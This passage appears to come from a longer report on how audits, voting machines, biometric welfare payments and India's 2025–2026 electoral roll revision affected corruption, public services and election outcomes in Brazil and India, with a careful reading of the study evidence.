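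Political campaigns also spread the audit findings. In Viçosa, a small town in Alagoas, a challenger campaigned with pamphlets about the audit and showed the findings on a large screen in the town centre. The mayor lost by 200 votes and blamed the CGU. Mayors with good reports used them in their campaigns. The audits thus helped challengers running against corrupt mayors, but could also help honest mayors stay in office.

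Later evidence shows that telling voters about wrongdoing does not always change how they vote. Kuipers, in *The Effect of Informing Voters About Incumbent Malfeasance in Brazil*, describes an experiment that Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo ran in Pernambuco in 2016. Two weeks before the municipal elections, they sampled 3,200 voters and gave some of them fliers saying whether the mayor had complied with the law in managing public money. After the election, they asked 2,577 of these people how they had voted. The fliers had no significant effect on their votes, whether the news about the mayor's accounts was good or bad.

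The same survey described an imaginary mayor praised for economic growth. Respondents who were also told that an auditing body had rejected this mayor's accounts were 44 percentage points less likely to support the mayor. To keep the comparison fair, this estimate includes only people whose own mayor's accounts had been rejected but who had received no flier. These voters disapproved of such conduct in principle, but similar voters who learned from a flier that their own mayor's accounts had been rejected did not act on it.

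The two findings may be less contradictory than they look. Rejected accounts are a vaguer charge than an overpriced road and a free apartment. A flier also reaches one person in private, whereas everyone in town may discuss a radio report and an opponent can campaign on it. Voters also care about a real mayor's other qualities, such as a record of handing out jobs and help. Kuipers suggests combining information with efforts to break up the networks that sustain vote buying.

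### Audits and favours

Spending audits may weaken those networks themselves. For *Government transparency and political clientelism*, Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2019) surveyed poor rural households in 40 municipalities in the dry interior of north-eastern Brazil. Clientelism is common there, partly because people without reliable water or health care often ask politicians for help. In the year after the 2012 election, 3.6 per cent of respondents had a request granted by a politician in office and 0.36 per cent by one out of office, so the practice favours incumbents.

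Auditors had visited 15 of the 40 municipalities, again chosen by lottery, between 2004 and 2012. In the 2012 campaign, candidates there promised benefits in exchange for votes about as often as candidates elsewhere, but delivered less. About 6.1 per cent of people in municipalities without an audit received what a candidate had promised. Audits lowered this share by 3.2 percentage points, or 52 per cent. Bobonis and colleagues infer that audits made it harder for politicians to pay for the benefits with municipal funds.

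Residents of audited places seem to have adjusted, as they were 4.5 points less likely to ask politicians for private help and 4.4 points less likely to say they would sell their vote for 100 reais. Some of the change outlasted the audited mayor. Delivery of promised benefits was still 2.1 points lower where the audit had taken place in the previous term.

If this is right, an audit can weaken a mayor even if voters never hear about it, because the mayor has fewer favours to give. But the evidence is weaker than the 3,685 interviews might suggest, because the lottery chose municipalities, not people, and only 15 municipalities had audits. The main effects were no longer significant once Bobonis and colleagues allowed for the number of irregularities auditors had found, and they call their findings preliminary. They also measured what all candidates delivered, so challengers may have lost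 some of their ability to buy votes too.

### A machine for counting votes

The electoral court introduced voting machines in the 1990s to make counting faster and cheaper, but they had a much larger effect on whose votes were counted.

Under the old system, a voter choosing a member of the state legislature had to write the candidate's name or five-digit number on a blank line. In São Paulo in 1998, 1,265 candidates ran for that office, so the ballot could not list them. According to the 1991 census, 23 per cent of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note. Clerks discarded any ballot they could not match to a candidate or party.

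The voting machine had a keypad like a telephone's. When a voter typed a number, the screen showed the candidate's name, party and photograph, and the voter could confirm the choice or start again. A wrong number brought up an error message instead of a photograph, so even someone who could not read would notice the mistake. The machine also took the voter through the five offices in order.

In 1998 Brazil did not have enough voting machines for the whole country, so the court gave them to municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. Almost all the others used paper ballots. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara) compares municipalities just above and just below this cut-off. About 90 per cent of the ballots cast for the state legislature were valid just above it, compared with 78 per cent just below. The difference was about 15 percentage points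 where illiteracy was high and 9 where it was low.

Turnout was the same on both sides of the cut-off, so the machines counted more votes from people who already went to the polls rather than bringing in new voters. There was no gap at the cut-off in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines. Less cheating during the count could in theory explain part of the change, but someone would have had to spoil more than a tenth of all paper ballots, and Fujiwara found little evidence of fraud on that scale.

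### From valid votes to health spending

To find out whether these voters changed policy, Fujiwara compared states, since the elections were for state offices. The method relies on differences between states in when voters received the machines. Suppose that 70 per cent of voters in one state live in municipalities above the cut-off, and 20 per cent in another. The machines reach these voters in 1998 and the remaining 30 and 80 per cent in 2002. If the machines increase spending, it should rise faster in the first state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002.

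Health spending followed this pattern. Fujiwara focused on it because poorer Brazilians depended on the public health service, while many richer ones paid for private care. Switching completely from paper ballots to voting machines raised the share of state budgets spent on health by 3.4 percentage points, compared with an average share of 9.9 per cent. The share rose gradually over two terms of office. Total spending did not clearly change, and the extra money for health seems to have come from administration.

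Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share of babies with a low birth weight fell by about half a percentage point, from an average of 7.7 per cent. More of these mothers had at least seven check-ups during pregnancy, though that estimate is imprecise. Neither measure clearly changed for mothers with more schooling.

Brazil has only 27 states, so something else could have produced this result. Most rival explanations are unlikely, though, because the other cause would have had to favour one group of states after 1998 and the other after 2002 without affecting municipal health budgets, which did not follow the pattern.

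The evidence on which parties gained is weaker. On a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), the average vote moved 0.22 points to the left where people voted by machine, but the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant in the narrowest comparison. The left-wing Workers' Party and Democratic Labour Party won a larger share of seats in the state legislatures. The legislatures' overall position also moved left, but that shift could be due to chance.

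It is unknown whether the machines hurt incumbents as such. The centre-right parties that controlled the national congress also governed most of the municipalities near the cut-off, so Fujiwara could not tell a loss for parties in power from a loss for parties on the right. There is little reason to credit the machines with the 2002 presidential victory of Lula, the Workers' Party's candidate. They barely changed the share of presidential votes that were valid, probably because most voters already knew how to vote in the race that got the most attention.

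The machines may have encouraged voter buying. Hidalgo and Nichter point out that when voting was on paper, corrupt officials could add votes to tally sheets or fill in blank ballots. Machines and a national computerised roll ended most of this, which made importing real voters more attractive to politicians who still wanted to cheat. Hidalgo said in MIT News' *A cleaner ballot box* that this was in one sense good news, because moving people costs more than inventing ballots and works mainly in small towns.

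### Why mayors could not block them

Mayors had strong reasons to resist the roll audits, but the electoral court set the limit that triggered an audit and did the calculation. Hidalgo and Nichter found no sign that municipalities whose mayors belonged to the president's or governor's party were more likely to fall within the limit. The audits were most vulnerable to interference in the local electoral offices that depended on the town hall for staff.

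The CGU also protected its audits with a lottery, which stopped officials from choosing whom to investigate. It hired auditors through a competitive examination, paid them well and had them work in teams under a supervisor. Ferraz and Finan found no evidence that auditors were more lenient towards allies of governors or of the president. The test is weak for the president's party, which held only about 4 per cent of the mayoralties in the study.

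Spending audits depended more on the media than voter-roll audits did. Once the electoral court had struck imported voters off the roll, they could not vote there, whether or not anyone reported it. A spending audit did not change who could vote, so its effect at the polls depended largely on voters learning what the auditors had found. Slough concludes in *Electoral Responses to Corruption Revelations* that governments which want audits to work should also protect the independence of the media. A mayor who owned or intimidated the only radio station in town could presumably have kept much of a bad report quiet.

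Both kinds of audit also needed money from the national government. A lack of funds limited the roll audits before 2007, and the number of municipalities in the spending lottery varied with the budget. In the lottery audits, the CGU examined how mayors spent federal money, not how ministers in Brasília did. The audits let the national government check local office-holders but gave local challengers no comparable check on it.

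## Biometric cards and electronic payments in Indian welfare programmes

Indian governments tried to prevent theft by changing how wages, pensions and food rations reached the poor, whereas Brazil's auditors looked for stolen money after mayors had spent it. The incumbents with the most to lose in India were programme officials, who could claim money in other people's names, and the superiors who sometimes took a share.

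Much of the evidence concerns the National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme, which promised every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. The national government provided most of the money and the states ran the scheme. Researchers tested new ways of paying the scheme's workers in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh and the eastern state of Bihar. In Jharkhand, next to Bihar, they tested fingerprint checks for subsidised food. In all three states a lottery decided which areas changed first.

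### How a wage went missing

In Andhra Pradesh, a supervisor called a field assistant recorded attendance on a paper roll. Clerks in the subdistrict office typed up the roll, and the state sent the wages through its district and subdistrict offices to workers' post office accounts. Workers were supposed to collect the cash themselves, but many, especially those who could not read, gave their documents to the field assistant, who withdrew the money for a group and handed it out in the village.

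Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, give an example of how an official could steal from both the state and a worker. A worker has earned 100 rupees. The field assistant reports 150 to the state and pays the worker 90, keeping 50 rupees of public money and 10 of the worker's. An official could also claim wages for "ghosts", people who did not exist, or for "quasi-ghosts", real villagers who had done no work and knew nothing of the claim. Over-reporting was more common than underpaying workers, perhaps because workers did not notice when officials over-reported.

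Honest payments were also late, taking 34 days on average when the law allowed 14. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* (2017) retells the case of Sahato, a young man in Chhattisgarh who built village roads for 20 days in 2009 and was still waiting for his wages three years later.

### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The state government began its Smartcard project in 2006. Staff took people's photographs and fingerprints, opened a bank account for each person and issued a card with a chip.

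| | Old system | Smartcard system |
|---|---|---|
| Route of the money | State, district office, subdistrict office, post office | State, bank, payments company, village agent |
| Where workers collected it | Post office, often far away | In the village |
| Proof of identity | Job card and passbook | Smartcard and fingerprint |

The village agent put the card into a hand-held reader, which selected one of the worker's ten fingers at random and compared its print with the one on the card. If they matched, the agent paid out the cash and the reader printed a receipt. Under state rules, agents were supposed to be women from the village who were not related to its officials. Field assistants still recorded the work and could exaggerate it, but it was now much harder for them to collect a cardholder's money without the cardholder present.

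The trial took place in eight districts where the government restarted the stalled project in 2010. A lottery put 112 subdistricts first in line, 139 in the middle and 45 last. The researchers compared the first and last groups, 157 subdistricts in an area with about 19 million people. The last group waited more than two years.

By mid-2012 only about half of the payments in the first group went to people with cards, so the results reflect a partial rollout. Workers in that group still received their wages six to ten days sooner than those in the comparison group and spent 22 minutes less collecting each payment. Households earned 24 per cent more from the work scheme, although government spending on it did not clearly change.

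Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that leakage from the work scheme fell from about 31 per cent of spending to 18 per cent. These percentages are less certain than the rise in earnings. Many households held more than one job card, so the researchers had to estimate how much the state had paid out per household. Leakage from the state's pension programme, which was lower to begin with, fell by almost half.

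Most of the improvement came from a fall in quasi-ghosts, real households that were officially paid but reported receiving nothing. In the comparison areas, they held about a quarter of the job cards with official payments. Smartcards cut this share by 8 percentage points. The share of households that had actually worked on the scheme rose by 7 points, from 42 per cent. Field assistants seem to have given real work to some of the people whose names they had been using. They could not make up their losses by inventing more workers, probably because the scheme's budget was capped.

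The share of pure ghosts did not fall, because the state still paid people without cards. The researchers first saw this as a loophole, but later thought it protected genuine workers who could not get a card or whose fingerprints the scanner rejected.

In villages that had switched to the new system, payments came just as quickly for people without cards, which suggests that the bank and the village agent sped up payments, rather than the fingerprint checks. But leakage fell only among cardholders. This comparison is weaker than the main one because people chose whether to enrol, and keen workers may have enrolled first.

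### What the politicians heard

Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that Smartcards reduced leakage from the work scheme by about US$38.5 million a year in the eight districts, at a cost to the government of about US$4 million. The officials who had been taking that money resisted the project. Some tried to influence the choice of village agents, and others tried to delay the project by pointing to the trouble it was causing recipients.

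Local officials also controlled much of the information that reached the state capital. They were much more likely to report bad stories about Smartcards than good ones, and in 2013 the government nearly scrapped the project. It kept the project partly because of the trial results and a survey of recipients. Among those with experience of the cards, 90 per cent of workers and 93 per cent of pensioners preferred the new system, and 3 per cent preferred the old one.

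The state's leaders were in a similar position to the ministers in Scott's account who had to rely on local officials to report a village's size. Smartcards had improved the records of who received money, but politicians still needed someone to ask the recipients directly whether the cards were working.

### Invoices instead of advances in Bihar

Bihar changed how money reached the village council but left the last step of the payment chain alone. Under the old system, the council received money for wages in advance. When the money ran out, officials in the subdistrict and then the district had to approve the council's request for more. This took three months on average. The council certified that it had spent the last instalment, but could wait months before entering the workers' names in the public database. By the time an auditor looked for a worker, that person might have moved away or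 forgotten the details.

In September 2012 the state stopped advancing wage money to village councils in some areas. Officials there had to enter each worker's name and wages in an online system, which then triggered a transfer from the state's account to the council's. An auditor could now take a recent list of names to the village and ask whether those people had worked. Subdistrict and district officials no longer approved the transfers, so they lost an opportunity to demand a share. Village heads estimated that such demands consumed 21 to 30 per cent of the scheme's spending.

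Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues point out in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* that this could have made theft worse. Only village officials could steal the wages directly, and their superiors in effect took a share. Without having to give up that share, village officials would keep more of each rupee they stole.

The lottery chose 69 of 195 subdistricts, in an area with 33 million people. Spending on the scheme was 24 per cent lower in the chosen subdistricts, where the state had stopped advances, than in the others. A survey of 9,670 households suggests that this was not simply because the reform had put people out of work. The share of people who had worked was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the chosen subdistricts, from a base of 3 per cent, though the difference was only weakly significant. Actual employment is therefore unlikely to have fallen by as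 much as the official records of work did.

Two other sources suggest that theft declined. The researchers compared the names of more than six million workers in the scheme's database with a census of 34 million people. Among job cards with a single name, the share that matched nobody in the census was about 5 per cent smaller where the reform applied. Some names failed to match because they were misspelt, but this should have been equally common in both groups. Officials also had to declare their personal wealth, and the median official in the reform areas declared about 10 per cent less in cash, savings, vehicles and other movable assets. Lying on a declaration was an offence, but officials wrote their own, so the declarations are weaker evidence than the spending records.

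The reform made workers wait longer for their wages. In the first few months, the wait was about 70 days in the comparison areas and 46 days longer in the reform areas. Many village officials had to travel to the subdistrict office to enter the names, and they put off the trip. The bank now received many small requests instead of a few large ones, and it let them pile up before processing them.

### A reform with no local defenders

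The state cancelled the Bihar pilot in April 2013, after seven months, because officials lobbied hard against it. The only figures available then came from the administration and showed lower spending and slower payments, so district officials could argue that the reform was destroying the scheme. The household survey that pointed to theft as the explanation did not start until May.

Bihar's villagers had little reason to defend the reform. In Andhra Pradesh, the money that stopped leaking went to workers, who told surveyors that they liked the new system. In Bihar, most of it went unspent, and villagers waited longer for their wages. The savings went to the national government, while the state government had to deal with angry officials.

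The national government had more reason to persist. Since 2012 it had been encouraging states to adopt a similar system that paid wages straight into workers' accounts, and in 2015 its rural development ministry cited the Bihar results to the cabinet when arguing for nationwide use. Banerjee and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare districts that adopted this system at different times. Wage spending fell by 19 per cent in the year of adoption and stayed lower for several years, so officials do not seem to have found a way round the system. Allowing each district its own trend reduces the estimate to about 14 per cent. There was no household survey this time, so Banerjee and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall came from less theft and how much from less work.

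One of the researchers, Santhosh Mathew, helped design the Bihar reform as the state's senior civil servant for rural development. The lottery and several independent sources reduce the risk that his involvement affected the results.

The reform therefore did little for Bihar's own leaders, but it strengthened the national government against district and village officials, who had used their place in the payment chain to take some of the money.

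### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

Smartcards were a state-level forerunner of Aadhaar, the national digital ID. Aadhaar links a twelve-digit number to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. The national government began issuing the numbers in 2010. By March 2017 it had issued 1.1 billion, according to VoxDev, and officials were requiring them for more and more benefits. Aadhaar later became a point of dispute when India revised its electoral rolls.

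In Jharkhand, households bought subsidised grain from licensed dealers. A dealer could record a sale to someone who had never come to the shop, then sell that grain at the market price. To prevent this, the state began in 2016 to require a household member to pass an Aadhaar fingerprint check at the shop. The three economists who had studied Smartcards tested this requirement in a randomised trial across 132 subdistricts with about 15 million recipients.

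The checks alone did not reduce leakage. Dealers still received the same amount of grain from the government, so they could divert some of it. But households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10 per cent less than they would have without the checks.

In 2017 the state also began using the shops' electronic records to decide how much grain to send. If a dealer received 100 sacks and recorded handing out 80, the state assumed the other 20 were still in the shop and sent 20 fewer the next month. If the dealer had already sold those 20 illegally, the shop then had too little grain for its customers. Leakage fell sharply after this change, and so did the amount of grain households received.

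Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) estimate in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* that 1.5 to 2 million genuine recipients lost their benefits at some point across both stages. Andhra Pradesh had avoided much of this harm by continuing to pay people without cards, which meant it also paid some ghost beneficiaries.

In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and co-authors object that summaries of the study gave the impression of experimental proof that Aadhaar checks had reduced leakage, when the study contained none. They are right about the fingerprint checks. Leakage fell when the state later changed grain deliveries, but it did not introduce that change by lottery, so the evidence is mainly a comparison of the months before and after. The harm to households without a linked number is better established, because the study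 measured it directly through the lottery.

Exclusion also gave the state government's opponents a cause. In September 2017 an eleven-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in Jharkhand's Simdega district after her family lost its ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. Campaigners said she had starved, while the state government blamed malaria.

### Why some states were slow to digitise

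State politicians may lose money from a cleaner system if local officials pass some of their bribes up to them. In *Corruption and Policy Outcomes in Indian States*, Bussell uses this idea to explain why states opened computerised service centres at such different speeds. At these centres, people could pay bills or get certificates and licences from several departments at one counter. Andhra Pradesh launched the first such policy in 1999. West Bengal, with a similar economy, waited until 2003, and four of the 20 states studied had no centres by 2006.

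The centres threatened politicians' income because officials in India often bought their posts. A clerk in a licensing office could collect bribes from the public, and paid superiors to keep the post. Politicians controlled transfers and took part of the proceeds, which helped to fund their next campaign. Illicit money was useful because the law limited spending by candidates but not by their supporters. An official in West Bengal told Bussell that "politicians worry about loss of money".

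Politicians could also hope to win votes by sparing people days of queuing. Bussell therefore expected early adoption where corruption was low and where the ruling party relied on poor and rural voters, who had the most trouble getting services. The Congress party had the strongest following among these voters.

The data fit both predictions. Among states that had not yet opened a centre, a state that scored one point higher on a ten-point corruption scale was 67 per cent less likely to open its first at any given time. States led by Congress were more than twice as likely as other states to open one. Income and the nearness of an election made no clear difference.

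These figures are only suggestive, because they come from about 20 states and a model with many variables, and the link with Congress appears only when all the variables are included. The corruption survey also dates from 2005, six years after the first centres opened, so the centres themselves may have made early adopters look less corrupt. Bussell partly addressed this by using corruption in services that the centres did not handle, such as the police, and found similar results.

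Politicians could also open centres that offered few services. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Jennifer Bussell on reforming Indian Public Services in the digital era*, some states offered fewer than 10 services in their centres and others more than 40. States with above-average corruption offered about 14 fewer than the rest. The centres could help users, who in Karnataka got their documents faster and paid less for them.

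### Did better payments win votes?

The evidence on votes is much weaker than the evidence on leakage. The three trials compared many subdistricts chosen by lottery and checked official records against what households said they had received, but none reported how people voted.

The elections that followed are weak evidence of whether these reforms helped incumbents. Congress governed Andhra Pradesh during the Smartcard trial, and in 2014 it lost every assembly seat in what remained of the state, mainly because voters were angry at the national Congress-led government's decision to split Andhra Pradesh in two. In Jharkhand, Modi's BJP was in power both nationally and in the state when people lost their rations. It won 11 of Jharkhand's 14 seats in the 2019 national election but lost the state election that December. The same voters had experienced the reform before both elections, so the reform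 alone cannot explain both results.

Indian commentators have often credited the BJP's success among poor voters to its welfare programmes. Ahmad (2024), in *Transfers and the rise of Hindu nationalism in India*, tested one version of this claim by studying a programme in Uttar Pradesh that gave one-off development funds to villages where at least half the residents belonged to the Scheduled Castes, groups that had long faced discrimination as "untouchables". The villages with the most Scheduled Caste residents received their money about six months before the 2019 national election, while the others could expect theirs later.

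Ahmad matched more than 6,300 villages by hand to the polling booths where their residents voted. In a regression discontinuity at the programme's cut-offs, neither money already received nor money still to come changed the BJP's vote share, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a sizeable effect. Turnout was 1.4 per cent higher in villages that could expect money later. Between 2014 and 2019, the BJP's vote share rose by about 9 points both in villages that qualified and in those that did not.

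This study did not test electronic payments. Money in a family's own account is more personal than a drain or a road for the whole village, so recipients might be more grateful to whoever sends it. Ahmad cites studies of cash transfers that found gains for incumbents in Uruguay and the Philippines, and one of a programme in Uganda that found little effect on votes.

The way benefits are allocated may matter more than the technology. Ahmad notes research finding that where politicians hand out some benefits at their own discretion and others by fixed rules, only the discretionary ones change votes. Local politicians can't offer an automatic payment in return for support. Spending audits seem to have had a similar effect in Brazil, leaving mayors with fewer favours to give. A national ruler who can decide who gets paid could still use an electronic system to reward supporters, as critics say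 of Venezuela's benefit card.

Ahmad's explanation is that parties in Uttar Pradesh compete fiercely for Scheduled Caste votes, so villagers probably expected any winner to keep the programme going. If so, the programme gave them no reason to prefer one party over another. At the national level, Aadhaar also continued after a change of government. A Congress-led government created it and promoted direct payments before the 2014 election, which it lost. Modi had criticised Aadhaar during the campaign, but as prime minister he kept it and greatly expanded its use.

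## India's revision of its electoral rolls, 2025–2026

In June 2025 the Election Commission of India, the constitutional body that runs national and state elections, began the Special Intensive Revision, which requires people already on the electoral roll to show again that they are entitled to be on it. People whose records do not match risk losing their vote, just as households in Jharkhand lost food when their records did not match. The commission started in Bihar and ordered further rounds in October 2025 and May 2026.

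Prime Minister Modi's BJP strongly supports the revision. Opposition parties say it removes their voters, and much of the argument concerns the 2026 state election in West Bengal. The BJP governed nationally, but in West Bengal it was the challenger to the incumbent Trinamool Congress (TMC), which had run the state since 2011.

### What voters had to prove

Indian officials have long updated the rolls for deaths, moves and new voters. In the 2025–2026 revision, every voter had to fill in extra forms and show a link to an old roll, according to The Straits Times' *Why India’s voter revision drive has stoked fear and anger* (2026). Ashok Lavasa, a former election commissioner, said that in earlier revisions officials relied on door-to-door checks and never asked registered voters to prove their eligibility again.

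In West Bengal the old roll dated from 2002, the year of the state's last intensive revision. People on it could point to their own entry, but a 30-year-old had to find a parent or another relative on it. Officials called voters without such a link "unmapped". Newslaundry (2026) puts them at 4.5 per cent of West Bengal's voters, slightly below the average of 5.3 per cent for 11 states and territories.

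Software then searched the entries for "logical discrepancies", such as mismatched names or odd family details. *In India, Citizens Brace for a Democratic Unraveling* (Khan 2026) describes seven siblings in Delhi who all received notices because they had all named the same parent. India's foreign minister, the economist Amartya Sen and Sukhbir Singh Sandhu, one of the three election commissioners, got notices too. Officers went to the homes of prominent people to check their papers, while most others had to take their documents to officials. *BJP Left Red-Faced After EC Backtracked on SIR* (Rao 2026) reports that in late September 2026 the commission promised home visits to everyone with such a notice.

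### Who could overrule the software

Local electoral registration officers decide whether a name stays on the roll, helped by booth-level officers who visit homes. They now do this work through ECINet, a national platform that the commission introduced in January 2026. *A Misguided Tech Solution is Putting India's Electoral Integrity at Risk* (Sinha, 2026) cites reporting by the newspaper The Indian Express that registration officers in Goa held hearings and concluded that several deleted voters were eligible and still lived at their registered addresses. But the officers could not restore the names through ECINet, so the voters had to apply as new voters.

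Commission officials reply that ECINet is decentralised and that only the designated local officers, not headquarters staff, can carry out legal functions on it (Mishra 2026, *Amid row, EC officials say ECINet functions decentralised*). Both accounts could be true, because even if nobody in Delhi can delete a name in Goa, whoever designs the platform decides which actions the officer in Goa can take on it.

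As an extra safeguard in West Bengal, about 700 judicial officers, supervised by the Calcutta High Court, ruled on 6 million disputed names. They restored more than half, so being flagged by an official or a program was a poor guide to whether a voter was ineligible. Anyone they struck off could appeal to a tribunal, but many cases were still undecided when the state voted (ISAS 2026, a brief from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore), so people who won their appeals later had missed the election.

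### How many names went missing

The economist Debraj Ray assembled the official figures for West Bengal in Ray (2026), in *SIR and the BJP’s Bengal Majority*:

| Change to West Bengal's roll | Voters (millions) |
|---|---|
| Roll in October 2025 | 76.64 |
| Left off the draft as dead | −2.42 |
| Left off the draft as shifted or absent | −3.21 |
| Left off the draft as duplicates or for other reasons | −0.20 |
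| Added after the draft | +0.19 |
| Administrative deletions after the draft | −0.55 |
| Deleted by judicial officers | −2.72 |
| Disputed names missing from the published lists | −0.04 |
| Roll on polling day | 67.70 |

*Rounding accounts for the small difference in the total.*

By July 2026 officials had removed more than 51.8 million voters from the rolls in 13 states and territories, according to The Reporters' Collective's *Did You Follow the Laid Down Rules During SIR?* (2026). They classed 60 per cent of these voters as "shifted", meaning that nobody found them at their registered address.

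By mid-October, opposition parties were citing a national total of more than 133 million names missing from the revised rolls, out of about 960 million registered voters. A commission breakdown seen by the news agency AFP listed about 28 million entries as dead voters and 10.4 million as duplicates, with millions more absent, moved or untraceable. If the two sets of figures cover the same rolls, dead voters and duplicates make up less than a third of the missing names.

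The commission objects to calling these names deletions, because many are missing only from a draft and eligible people can still apply. This is legally correct, but in West Bengal few people got back on in time. The draft left off 5.82 million names, and by the end of February officials had added only 0.19 million, some of them presumably first-time voters. Many of the missing had died or moved away, so these numbers do not measure how many eligible people lost their vote.

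### The case for the revision

West Bengal's roll badly needed correcting. Ray, who dislikes the BJP's politics, checked the figure of 2.42 million dead voters against the state's death rate. About 420,000 registered voters die there each year, so the figure represents roughly five and a half years of deaths that earlier updates had missed. This is plausible for a roll that officials had not thoroughly revised since 2002.

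The BJP also accuses its opponents of inconsistency. In *'Politics of convenience'* (The New Indian Express, 2026), a party spokesman recalls that Congress, now the main national opposition party, claimed in 2018 that Andhra Pradesh's rolls held about 5 million duplicate names and demanded their removal. In *The Right to Vote* (2026), S. Y. Quraishi, a former chief election commissioner and a fierce critic of the revision, accepts that officials must remove dead voters and duplicates, but objects to making eligible people meet onerous document requirements to stay on the rolls.

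The Supreme Court upheld the revision in May 2026 as consistent with electoral law and the constitution, but the scope of the judgment is disputed. Jain (2026), in *Is ECI Correct In Saying Supreme Court Upheld Its New Form 6*, questions whether the court examined a declaration that the Election Commission now attaches to the form for new voters.

The commission also says it must keep foreign nationals off the rolls. BJP leaders have long alleged that undocumented migrants from Bangladesh, particularly Muslims, have registered fraudulently. There is much less public evidence for this than for the backlog of deaths. The commission has not said how many ineligible people the revision found, and according to The Reporters' Collective, it has not disclosed whether it compiled a list of suspected non-citizens in West Bengal.

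### Muslims among the flagged voters

Muslims have mostly voted against the BJP, so their share of the flagged voters matters politically. In Delhi, The Hindu newspaper found that Muslims made up about 20 per cent of voters flagged for logical discrepancies but 13.6 per cent of the electorate. In West Bengal, where Muslims are about 27 per cent of the electorate, the Sabar Institute, a Kolkata research group, looked at more than 2.7 million voters who had submitted documents but whose cases still went to judicial officers. It put the Muslim share of this group at roughly 70 per cent. The 2.7 million figure matches the number of voters the judicial officers finally deleted, not the 6 million whose cases they heard.

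These gaps do not by themselves show that anyone intended to remove Muslims. A rule that flags people when many of them name the same parent will catch more members of any community with large families, and a spelling rule will catch more people whose names officials write in several ways. But the commission chose the rules and could have tested them for these effects. Sabir Ahamed, director of the Sabar Institute, calls the system untested AI. The transparency campaigner Anjali Bhardwaj complains that the public cannot see how the algorithms choose whom to flag.

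Removal from the rolls has also affected more than people's right to vote. The Supreme Court has said that exclusion from a roll does not make anyone a non-citizen. But AFP reports that the West Bengal authorities told officials to withhold welfare benefits from people removed from the rolls, and Indian media have reported that police detained some of those people and pushed some across the border into Bangladesh. The government was using answers it had collected for one purpose to serve another, as the American government did with census answers in 1942.

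### Did the deletions decide West Bengal?

The BJP won 207 of the state's 294 seats, well above the 148 needed for a majority, and formed its first government there. The simplest test of whether deletions mattered is to count the BJP seats where they outnumbered the winning margin. The answer depends on which deletions one counts:

| Deletions counted | BJP seats where they exceeded the margin | BJP total without those seats |
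|---|---|---|
| By judicial officers | 26 | 181 |
| By judicial officers, plus voters classed as shifted or absent | 69 | 138 |
| All, including the dead | 102 | 105 |

The first two rows are Ray's. The third uses a Sabar Institute count that appears in The Caravan's *Control All, Delete*.

The test assumes that every deleted person would have voted and chosen the runner-up. Ray used less extreme assumptions. Turnout in the election was about 92 per cent. If the voters in the second row had turned out at that rate, about 95 per cent of those who voted would have had to choose the runner-up for the BJP to lose its majority. In the 69 seats, the runner-up won 41 per cent of the vote on average.

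In the seat of Rajarhat New Town, however, the BJP won by 316 votes after judicial officers had deleted 24,132 people from the roll. Nobody knows how those people would have voted. Newslaundry's *4 tests, 1 question* (2026) points out that the voters whom judicial officers deleted could have supported Congress, the Left or the BJP itself.

The political scientists Bhanu Joshi and Neelanjan Sircar argue that comparing deletions with margins does not capture how a changed roll can alter a whole contest. In *Data analysis* (Joshi and Sircar 2026), published by Scroll, they instead asked whether the BJP gained more ground where the roll shrank more. They measured how much each constituency's roll shrank between the 2024 national election and the 2026 state election, and how much the gap between the BJP's and the TMC's vote shares changed between 2021 and 2026.

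In the median constituency the roll shrank by 9.6 per cent. Each percentage point of shrinkage went with a shift of about 0.38 points towards the BJP, a relationship very unlikely to be due to chance. Across the state, the gap between the BJP and the TMC moved 14.8 points in the BJP's favour, and in Joshi and Sircar's model 3.8 of those points are associated with the smaller rolls. Without those 3.8 points, the swing would have been 11 points, and the BJP would have won about 163 seats in the model, with an 89 per cent chance of a majority. A further 2-point shift to the TMC across the state would have cut that chance to below half.

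### Is the link causal?

In a hypothetical constituency with 100,000 voters split evenly between the BJP and the TMC, removing 10,000 voters would directly give the BJP a lead of 3.8 points only if those removed favoured the TMC by about two to one. If only half of them would have voted, because the others had died, moved or lost interest, that half would have to favour the TMC by about five to one.

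Such a lean is believable among the mostly Muslim voters whom judicial officers deleted, but less so among everyone whom booth officers recorded as absent, shifted, dead or duplicate. If missing votes were the whole explanation, the relationship between deletions and swings should be clearly stronger for the first group. Joshi and Sircar found nearly the same relationship for late deletions (0.41 points), most of them by judicial officers, as for the others (0.39). The estimates are not precise enough to settle the matter, but they suggest that something else links deletions and swings.

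At least two other causes could explain why seats with more deletions had larger swings against the TMC. Ray found that booth officers removed the most people in and around Kolkata, where residents move often. If city voters turned against the TMC over corruption or the 2024 rape and murder of a doctor at the city's R. G. Kar hospital, seats there would have had both large deletions and large swings even if the deletions had no effect. Deletions were also disproportionately high in constituencies with many Muslims, which usually backed the TMC, according to ISAS. If some voters there left the TMC for unrelated reasons, its lead over the BJP would have narrowed even without the deletions. Each of Joshi and Sircar's regressions uses a single measure of deletions to explain the swing, so they cannot separate the effects of these causes from the effect of the revision.

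Their comparison with Bihar helps only a little. Constituencies with more deletions there did not move towards the BJP-led alliance. This rules out that any shrinking roll automatically favours the BJP, but not a cause specific to West Bengal. The roll in Bihar's median constituency also shrank by only 3 per cent, so an effect would have been harder to detect. Joshi and Sircar say they have not shown that the revision caused the BJP's victory.

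Ray looked for deliberate targeting and found signs of it only in the deletions by judicial officers, who removed about 15 more voters per thousand in seats the BJP already held than elsewhere, after allowing for distance to Bangladesh and other differences. Booth officers removed about 9 fewer per thousand in those seats, though that estimate is only weakly significant, and total deletions showed no clear partisan pattern. Ray interprets the judicial deletions as strong evidence of strategy, but it is not obvious how a BJP legislator would have influenced 700 judicial officers.

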